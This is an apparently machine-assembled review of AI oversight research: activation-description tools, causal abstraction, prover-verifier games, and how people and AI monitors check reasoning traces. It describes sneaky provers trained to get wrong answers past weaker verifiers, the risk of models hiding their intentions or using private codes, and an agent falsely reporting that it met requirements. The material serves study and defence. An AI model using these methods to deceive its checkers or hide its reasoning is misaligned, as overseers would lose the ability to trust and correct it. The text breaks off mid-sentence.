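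Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. Before Opus wrote the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The poem then ended in the new rhyme about half the time. In a more demanding test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number, even though the edit didn't tell it to.

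### When a description works but isn't true

A description can help rebuild an activation even when much of it is false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four tools Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the tools' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

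Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained the tool on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They propose a different reward that slows the rise and preserves most of the benefit.

The 76–93% figure probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. The judges compared each claim with the text before the activation, and a correct claim about the model's plans can fail that test. The claim that the model was planning to use "rabbit" would have failed, because the first line of the couplet mentions only a carrot.

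Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's claims about themes were more reliable than its claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool got the subject right but named a source that the text never mentioned. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. An overseer can therefore put more trust in a description such as "the model is thinking about how it will be graded" than in an alleged quotation.

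Šekrst and Geld object to the test itself. Reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, as a fingerprint identifies a person, but not that it accurately describes what the activation does. Their main example is evaluation awareness, where descriptions suggest that a model believes it is being tested. Such descriptions became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. But an activation that only detected artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, so the evidence doesn't justify calling it a belief.

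The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which a false phrase reliably stands for something else. Anthropic's team found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports false wording that helped the verbaliser's own reconstructor, and uses a separately trained reconstructor to detect it. If only the original reconstructor can use a phrase, an overseer shouldn't take the phrase literally.

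Even a reliable tool of this kind may miss some of a model's processing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can put only a privileged set of its internal representations into words, and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic.

### Testing a whole account of the network

Steering tests one direction at a time, while causal abstraction tests whether a complete high-level account, such as an algorithm with named steps, matches what a network does. The central idea in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) is that the network and the algorithm should respond the same way when someone changes their intermediate steps. This is stricter than comparing outputs, since two different rules can give the same output.

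Suppose a network receives two pairs of coloured shapes and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. For red, red, blue, green, the results are "match" and "no match", so the answer is "no". If we change the first result to "no match" by hand, the algorithm answers "yes".

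To make the same change inside the network, a researcher needs an alignment map φ, which converts activations into variables such as "first pair matches". The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on a second input whose first pair doesn't match, and record the activation.
2. Run it on the original input, apply φ, and replace only the variable for the first pair with the recorded one.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
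4. Check whether the answer has changed to yes.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The weak point is the map φ, which researchers usually train to make the swaps work. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions, chiefly that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and can lead to every possible output. Roughly speaking, φ can then recover the input, carry out the algorithm's computation itself, and select an activation that produces the required answer, so the network only has to supply the input and deliver the output.

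The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out examples. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The maps reached 100% on language models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. An overseer who saw only that score would have concluded that an untrained network contained an algorithm for tracking names.

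Restricting φ to linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it, mostly removes the problem. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. The restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no exception was known in a pretrained language model, though there are some in small networks trained on simple tasks.

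Linear maps can mislead researchers too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can combine causally unrelated features into what looks like the variable the researcher hoped to find. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

This objection applies less to the Blocksworld arrows, because Kharlapenko and colleagues calculated them by averaging and never trained them to change the answer. Where researchers have trained a map, an overseer can ask them to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the algorithm is probably in the map rather than the network.

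## Turning a solution into a form a weaker checker can follow

Researchers who look for abstractions inside a network have to translate them into familiar concepts themselves. A developer could instead have the model solve a problem using whatever concepts work for it, then explain the solution in concepts the overseer knows. Similarly, a programmer who finds a bug by instinct can write a report that a colleague can check line by line. It is hard to choose what to reward, because rewarding explanations that convince a reader also rewards convincing explanations of wrong answers.

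### A game between a prover and a verifier

A prover-verifier game deals with this by producing convincing wrong explanations on purpose and training the checker on them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran such a game at OpenAI with school word problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A strong model, the prover, plays two roles. In its helpful role it tries to write a correct solution that a much weaker model, the verifier, will accept. In its sneaky role it tries to get a wrong solution accepted. The training goes in rounds:

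1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. Train a fresh verifier to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones.
3. Train a fresh prover by reinforcement learning, giving it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start the next round.

The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Suppose a solution scores 1.5 points above average. In the helpful role, the prover gains 1.5 if the solution is correct and loses 1.5 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. In either role, the prover loses one point if a solution scores below average.

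A trick that works in one round appears, correctly labelled, in the next verifier's training data, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After the first round, the sneaky solution sets the problem up correctly and then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. After the third, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic in the later version is right, but it uses the wrong number. Small models made the same kind of mistake in their traces on artificial school problems, where checking the arithmetic alone caught nothing.

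Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, and it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. Throughout that training, a very small classifier could tell which role had written a solution. A verifier could therefore have learned to accept solutions written in one style without learning to check the mathematics. With the more successful reward, the same kind of classifier performed close to chance by the last round.

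The gap in ability between the prover and the verifier mattered too. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, the prover ended up writing rambling filler. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything, and that a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures.

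### The legibility tax

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover on correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four people who did no better than chance. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

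Solutions from the helpful prover were as easy to judge at the end of the game as those of the original model, and people became faster and more accurate at judging over the rounds. But the game achieved only half the gain in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, whereas OpenAI's monitorability tax is mainly extra computation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for training for correctness alone, which would mean that the original model scored around 40%.

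The prover learned to write for a small model, and this also helped people, although no human judgements went into its training. However, people only had to mark each solution right or wrong, so the experiment shows that they could spot errors, but not that they understood the method. Evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. People judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed.

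The method also needs problems with known answers, but an overseer most needs help where nobody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legibly on one kind of problem will also do so on others, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this. They also think they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because the same text had to serve as the prover's working memory and as an explanation for the verifier. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof.

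### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built a version of this. They train a solver *s* only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A translator *τ* reads the problem *x* and the solver's solution *s*(*x*) and rewrites the solution for a verifier *v*, which scores the rewritten solution between 0 and 1. A sneaky translator *τ*′ also sees the correct answer and tries to argue convincingly for a different one. RLAD also splits the work between two models, but its abstractions help a solver find an answer rather than help a checker judge one, as a translation does.

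The system should meet three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** *τ*(*s*(*x*)) ends in the same answer as *s*(*x*).
- **Completeness:** if that answer is correct, *v*(*x*, *τ*(*s*(*x*))) = 1.
- **Soundness:** *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 for every text *z* that ends in a wrong answer.

Kim and Lee prove that

(*v*\*, *τ*\*, *τ*′\*) is an equilibrium ⇔ *τ*\* is faithful, and *v*\* and *τ*\* are complete and sound

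In an equilibrium, the verifier first commits to a way of judging, the translators respond as well as they can, and none of the three could do better by changing strategy. Part of the proof shows that the verifier can't give a positive score to any wrong text in an equilibrium, because the sneaky translator could then do better by writing that text.

The theorem doesn't require the verifier to be weak or the text to contain a proof. A verifier that knew every answer could satisfy completeness and soundness by checking only the last line. If the game produces readable proofs, it does so because the verifier used in practice can't solve the problems well enough alone.

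In the experiments, the solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, all small and old by 2026 standards. Kim and Lee trained on 16,000 school word problems and ran eight rounds. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
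| Single prover, as in the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The tax has almost disappeared, but the design nearly guarantees that. The translator receives the solver's final answer and is instructed to end with it, which it did in 99.8% of test cases. The single prover's low score may also exaggerate the benefit of separating the two jobs. That prover had to write its proof without any rough working first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

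They didn't test the translations on people. They observe that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but one of their samples shows how a shorter text can be harder to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The translation from the eighth round gives 42 for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's text from the same round has the same two calculations and ends with 126. To tell the honest text from the misleading one, the reader has to notice the missing step and do it. Anyone can add 42 and 126, but in a harder problem the checker might be unable to do the missing step.

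### A valid translation can hide the route to the answer

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness in a reasoning trace. A translator that turned a log of the domino search into the colour argument would be faithful in Kim and Lee's sense, even though the proof includes none of the search.

Kirchner and colleagues treat legibility and explainability as separate properties. In their account, a legible solution lets the reader verify the answer, regardless of how the prover arrived at it. That is enough for a mathematical proof, but for a decision such as refusing a loan, the overseer also needs to know the real reason.

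The translator is instructed to use exactly the solver's reasoning. But the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score, so training will favour a tidier argument than the solver's if it reaches the same answer and scores higher. One could test for this by changing a step in the solver's working but not its final answer, and seeing whether the translation changes, much as Somov and colleagues tested checklists. Kim and Lee report no such test.

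A separate translator still has an advantage for oversight. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to be legible might encourage a model to hide its intentions. Training only the translator to satisfy a verifier avoids putting that pressure on the solver's own trace. An overseer could then use the translation to check the answer and search the original trace for signs of a bad motive. A disagreement between the two would be worth investigating.

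### Marking the model's current answer as it reasons

A translation arrives when the reasoning is over, which may be too late to redirect an agent. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, trained models to insert markers, called cues, while they reason. One cue introduces the model's current best answer, another announces that it will keep reasoning, and a third announces that it will stop. The training examples come from the model's own traces:

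1. Cut an ordinary trace off after each step, add a line stating that time has run out, and record the answer the model gives.
2. Return to the full trace and insert an answer cue wherever that answer changed.
3. After each inserted answer, add the cue to continue or to stop.
4. Fine-tune the model on the marked traces.

In the maze study by Okcu and colleagues, interrupting a model showed that it had usually settled on a choice well before stating it. Behaviour cues record this information in the trace, so the overseer can get it without interrupting the model.

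The training did not lower performance. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 62.5% to 69.2%, and GLM-Z1-9B's rose from 54.4% to 56.7%. Both models also did at least as well as before in a cooking game and in a grid world with hazards. A monitor can also try to steer the model by inserting cues itself. On AIME, both models always stopped when a monitor inserted the stop cue, but they continued only about a third of the time when it inserted the cue to continue. In the cooking game, the two models stopped in 55% and 63.5% of cases when given the stop cue.

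Cui and colleagues then trained a weaker model to save tokens by stopping the reasoning once the right answer had appeared, or when the attempt would never reach it. When this monitor read the full reasoning on AIME, it learned to stop just before the reasoning model would have stopped anyway, and it was poor at recognising hopeless attempts. Another monitor saw only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, so it had to learn from the pattern of changes. It correctly removed up to half of the wasted tokens. For this task, the full reasoning was a distraction, and a much coarser description worked better.

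Safety was harder to predict. In the grid world, an agent has to reach a series of objects while obeying an instruction, such as to avoid water or lava. A language model trained to predict whether the reasoning would lead to an unsafe action remained unreliable, even with cues. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, never exceeded 66%. The cues made each proposed action easy to find, but the monitor still had to determine whether the action was safe.

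A monitor made of simple rules detected unsafe actions with an F1 score of 99.54%. When the agent chose an unsafe action, the monitor replaced it with the latest safe one the agent had considered, which was possible in over 80% of such cases. The share of successful runs rose from 46% to 96%. Much of that rise may come from blocking unsafe actions, since a run fails if the agent breaks its instruction too often. The comparison did not include a monitor that blocks unsafe actions without using the cues.

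The cues show what the model would answer at each point, but not why. They also work best when an answer fits in a few words. If the answer is longer than the reasoning, Cui and colleagues suggest having the model keep the answer in a separate document.

### When a translation has to exist

A translator can succeed only if the overseer's concepts can express the solution. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when this is guaranteed. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latents, meaning variables that neither can observe directly. Alice could be an AI model and Bob its overseer. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that her latent Λ_A is a function of his latent Λ_B, so that he could work out its value from what he already tracks.

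She can be sure if her latent is natural, which means that it satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation. Once someone knows Λ, seeing one part of the world tells them nothing more about the other:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to determine Λ:

H(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

H(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after someone has seen *X*₁. If Λ is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, for example, little uncertainty remains, because a measurement in any one region gives the temperature of the whole. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region is almost no help in predicting the motion of those in a distant region.

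The theorem assumes that Bob's latent satisfies mediation too, as any full explanation of how the two parts are connected should. It then states that

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = 0 for every latent Bob might use ⇔ Λ_A is natural

Bob's latent must contain everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. Alice's latent can be computed from either part alone, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, if Alice's latent can be computed from any latent Bob is allowed to choose, it can be computed from *X*₁ and from *X*₂, because Bob could choose either one as his latent.

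### A coin seen through two batches of flips

The theorem also works approximately. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Bob tracks the exact bias, which satisfies mediation because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. Alice records only whether the first batch was mostly heads or mostly tails.

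Someone who saw only the second batch could nearly always guess Alice's record, except when the coin is close to fair. The uncertainty that remains averages 0.058 bits, where the result of a fair flip has 1 bit. In the theorem, the errors ε in the two conditions add up to a limit on how much can be lost in translation:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_mediation + 2 × ε_redundancy = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Bob can therefore translate "mostly heads" almost perfectly, as "a bias above one half". Alice can't translate in the other direction, because her record doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. "Mostly heads" comes close to redundancy but falls well short of mediation. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second probably had about 900 too, and that description doesn't capture the connection.

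She could record more detail. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the table gives rough estimates for three possible records. The first error column is for redundancy and the second is for mediation. A natural latent would have zeros in both.

| What Alice records about the first batch | Uncertainty for someone who saw only the second | Shared information she fails to capture |
|---|---|---|
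| Mostly heads or mostly tails | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Share of heads, to the nearest of 10 bands | 0.4 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Share of heads, to the nearest of 100 bands | 2.8 bits | under 0.1 bits |

The coarsest record is easy to translate but explains little of what the batches share. The finest explains nearly all of it, but much of its detail is due to chance in the first batch and can't be recovered from the second. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die or coin to be approximately natural, but none of these three ways of recording it comes close to satisfying both conditions. They also note that some situations have no natural latent.

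When its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but it doesn't help anyone find the function connecting them, which could be too complicated for a person to work out. Alice and Bob also still have to discover which words refer to which latents. The guarantee requires them to agree in their predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it doesn't apply where a model predicts better than its overseer, which is often where the model is most useful.

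### Teaching the overseer a new concept

If a model's concept isn't determined by anything the overseer keeps track of, rewording it in familiar terms won't convey it. A translator could instead spell out the concept's consequences case by case, or find another argument for the same answer. Otherwise, the overseer has to learn something new.

Chess programs may already have such concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The drop shows that the human ideas became harder to find, but not what replaced them or whether a person could learn it.

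In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such concepts. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal representations for concepts that were new to people and teachable, and chose chess positions to illustrate each one. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions before and after studying solved examples. The researchers report that all four improved, but describe the study as preliminary and small. With only four players, practice could account for some of the improvement.

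The grandmasters learned from examples and had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common. Go players seem to learn from AI in a similar way. In Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), a top player says learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling". According to the article, the best players still haven't worked out the general principles behind AI moves. An overseer with such a feeling might recognise a good move without being able to explain why it is good.

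Two papers propose judging this kind of teaching by what the person can do afterwards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a machine learner "strong" if it can state what it has learned in explicit symbols, and "ultra-strong" if its explanation also measurably improves a person's performance. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) tests whether the person can predict the value of a model's concept on new examples. For an input *x* and output *y*, the concept has a value *c* = *f*(*x*, *y*), the person guesses a value *ĉ*, and the score is how often the two match. For example, if a model explains that it prefers flowery answers, a person who has understood this should be able to predict how it will rate answers they haven't discussed.

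The second test is better for an overseer, because someone can predict that a model will prefer flowery answers while thinking that preference is bad. The chess study measured something closer to agreement. AlphaZero's moves counted as the correct answers, so grandmasters scored higher by choosing those moves more often, and learning to spot AlphaZero's mistakes would not have raised a player's score.

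## How well people and AI monitors check traces at different levels of detail

An overseer usually has a few minutes to read a finished trace and decide whether to accept the answer. Developers can present the trace as full text, a summary, a list of steps or a diagram. Several experiments have compared how well people and AI monitors find mistakes in each format.

### The level of the reasoning and the level of the display

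An interface can display a model's reasoning at a different level from the one the model used. If a model searches the cut chessboard square by square, an interface could show the whole log, fold it into a tree, or reduce it to "tried every placement and found no tiling". None of these displays would contain the colour argument, because the model never used it.

The colour proof is short, and a reader can check all of it. The one-line summary of the search is also short, but it leaves out the work, so a reader has to trust it or open the log. Most of the experiments on checking vary how the reasoning is displayed without changing the reasoning itself.

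### Six formats for the same problem

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people from university classes on school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. GPT-5 had solved each problem in six formats:

- **Direct answer:** the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning.
- **Step by step:** the model reasons in plain text before answering.
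- **Majority vote:** the model solves the problem five times and the most common answer wins.
- **Plan first:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Subproblems:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Template:** the model adapts a general method from a stored collection.

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants had to pick the faulty step, answer "no error" or say they couldn't tell.

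| Format | Noticed a planted error | Picked the right step | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

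People noticed errors about equally often in every format (92–96%), although "I can't tell" counted as noticing. The formats differed much more in how often people found the error. In the third column, which covers only people who picked a step, nearly everyone picked the right one with plain steps, compared with 57% with plan-first solutions. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. People may mistake an error in carrying out a plan for an error in the plan itself, though the study didn't test this.

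Lim and colleagues also conclude that the formats people prefer cause more false alarms. The evidence for this is weaker, because plan-first solutions produced only three more false alarms than plain steps.

Explicit plans made a solution's structure slightly easier to see. When asked where the reasoning changed direction, 64% of participants pointed to a step in the template format, 60% in the plan-first format and 58% in the plain-steps format. They agreed much less about which step mattered most. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, they scored 0.11 for templates, 0.26 for plans and 0.30 for plain steps.

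Participants also trusted plain steps the most, rating their willingness to rely on them at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for plans, and found them easiest to understand. But these ratings came from a separate problem without planted errors, so they don't show whether people would have trusted a faulty solution less. The paper doesn't report how long participants took.

### The same steps as text, code or a graph

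Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, controlled the content more tightly by generating four displays from a single encoding of each solution. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The plain-text version gives the width as 60 inches, or 5 feet. A program-like display would have a line such as "width = 10 × 6 / 12", and a graph would connect the number of tiles and their size to the width. The fourth display showed the same text one step at a time.

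In the study, 125 undergraduates each used one display to judge ten solutions to school word problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. The students had no time limit.

| Display | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
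| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive displays led to significantly higher scores than plain text on both accuracy measures, but they did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy at judging solutions. No pair of displays differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for all three measures, probably because of a copying error, so the comparisons between pairs are more useful.

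Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, better than the average for any display. The first column therefore partly measures how suspicious students were. Finding the faulty step is a better test, and on that students scored 19 points higher with the graph than with plain text.

Interactive text accounts for 13 of those 19 points without changing the notation. Like the other interactive displays, it added a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and a panel that kept the question in view. These aids may explain most of the gain. Students rated the graph highest for overall satisfaction, but the researchers did not ask them how confident they were in each judgement.

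Differences between displays were not significant for any of the nine types of error, such as a wrong unit or a missing step. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits apply to errors in general. But each student saw only one example of each type, so there were only about 31 answers per display for each type. If a graph helped a lot with missing steps but not at all with wrong units, this study would probably have missed the difference.

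### Full traces and summaries

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that their participants mostly couldn't solve, from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants were 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

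| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56.2% |
| The full trace | 76% | 45% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60.4% |

The rejection rates can be calculated from the paper's other figures. Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, which seems too strong. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2, so it gave people some useful information, but it didn't help them catch wrong answers. The summary had little effect in either direction. Only the arguments for and against noticeably raised the rejection rate, and the 6-point gain could be chance with groups this small.

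Long traces are also tiring to read. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who diagnosed errors in them complained about length, repetition and abrupt jumps. Some started with the plan, some started with the key assumptions, and some looked for repetition as a sign of a problem. A summary that keeps the plan and drops the repetition would help some of these readers but remove a sign that others look for.

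### Checking an agent that uses a computer

An agent's trace contains actions and web pages as well as reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies run at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the standard display, which lists every action and groups them under short summaries. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

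The second study tried three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, marked which the agent had met, and stated its assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy overall | Average time |
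|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants' comments suggest another reason for the flowchart's low score. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A list of sensible steps can hide a mistake in how the agent carried one of them out.

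For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one, with about five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Standard display | New display |
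|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with each display. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because nobody using it rejected a right answer. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the other, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no real difference.

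The confidence figures are more worrying. With the standard display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second check whenever confidence was low. This difference disappeared with the new display. The evidence is thin because there were only 11 wrong acceptances per display, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence on those answers barely excludes zero.

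The researchers had filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

Participants in both later studies liked the lists of assumptions, which show a reader some of what the agent left out or took for granted. But one participant pointed out that a reader could check individual facts and still not know whether the agent had searched thoroughly. An overseer who samples lines from the domino log has the same problem.

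### AI monitors and longer traces

The way a trace presents the work can affect an AI monitor's decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, producing 4,551 judgements. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with a suitable price, good food and good service. The monitor is given four candidates, seven excerpts from reviews and a recommendation, which it accepts or rejects. A wrong recommendation always fails exactly one criterion, and one of the excerpts reveals the failure. In this task, that excerpt is a diner's complaint about an $80 meal for two.

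The recommendation came with one of four traces:

1. No trace.
2. A four-step summary.
3. A walkthrough that claims to have checked each criterion.
4. The same walkthrough with an additional claim to have rechecked one criterion. For wrong recommendations, this was the criterion that the restaurant failed.

The researchers generated the traces from templates, so the longer ones added claims of careful work but no new evidence. The monitors rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when they saw no trace and 100% when they saw either of the two longest traces. In 98% of these rejections, they identified the right criterion.

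But they also rejected more correct recommendations as the traces grew. On average, this false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% when the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described. The table shows the change from no trace to the longest trace.

| Monitor | Excerpts without restaurant names | Excerpts with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% to 96% | 25% to 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% to 75% | 26% to 54% |
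| Gemma 3 27B | 37% to 58% | 5% to 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% to 30%, 26% to 37% | little change |

Without restaurant names, about 60% of the false alarms were attributed in the monitor's explanation to not being able to identify which restaurant a review was about. Adding names eliminated this problem but not the effect of longer traces. In many of the remaining cases, the monitor rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed one of the criteria. Qwen's confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Gemma's confidence was more useful because the gap was larger (75.6 and 91.3).

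### Why visible errors make detection easy

The monitors in this test caught nearly every error even without a trace, because they could compare the recommendation with the reviews. False claims of checking didn't make them ignore that evidence. The test doesn't show whether a more detailed trace would help them find a mistake that appears only in the reasoning.

Near-perfect detection also makes it hard to say what the longer traces changed. Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory, which separates a monitor's ability to tell right from wrong, *d*′, from its strictness, *c*:

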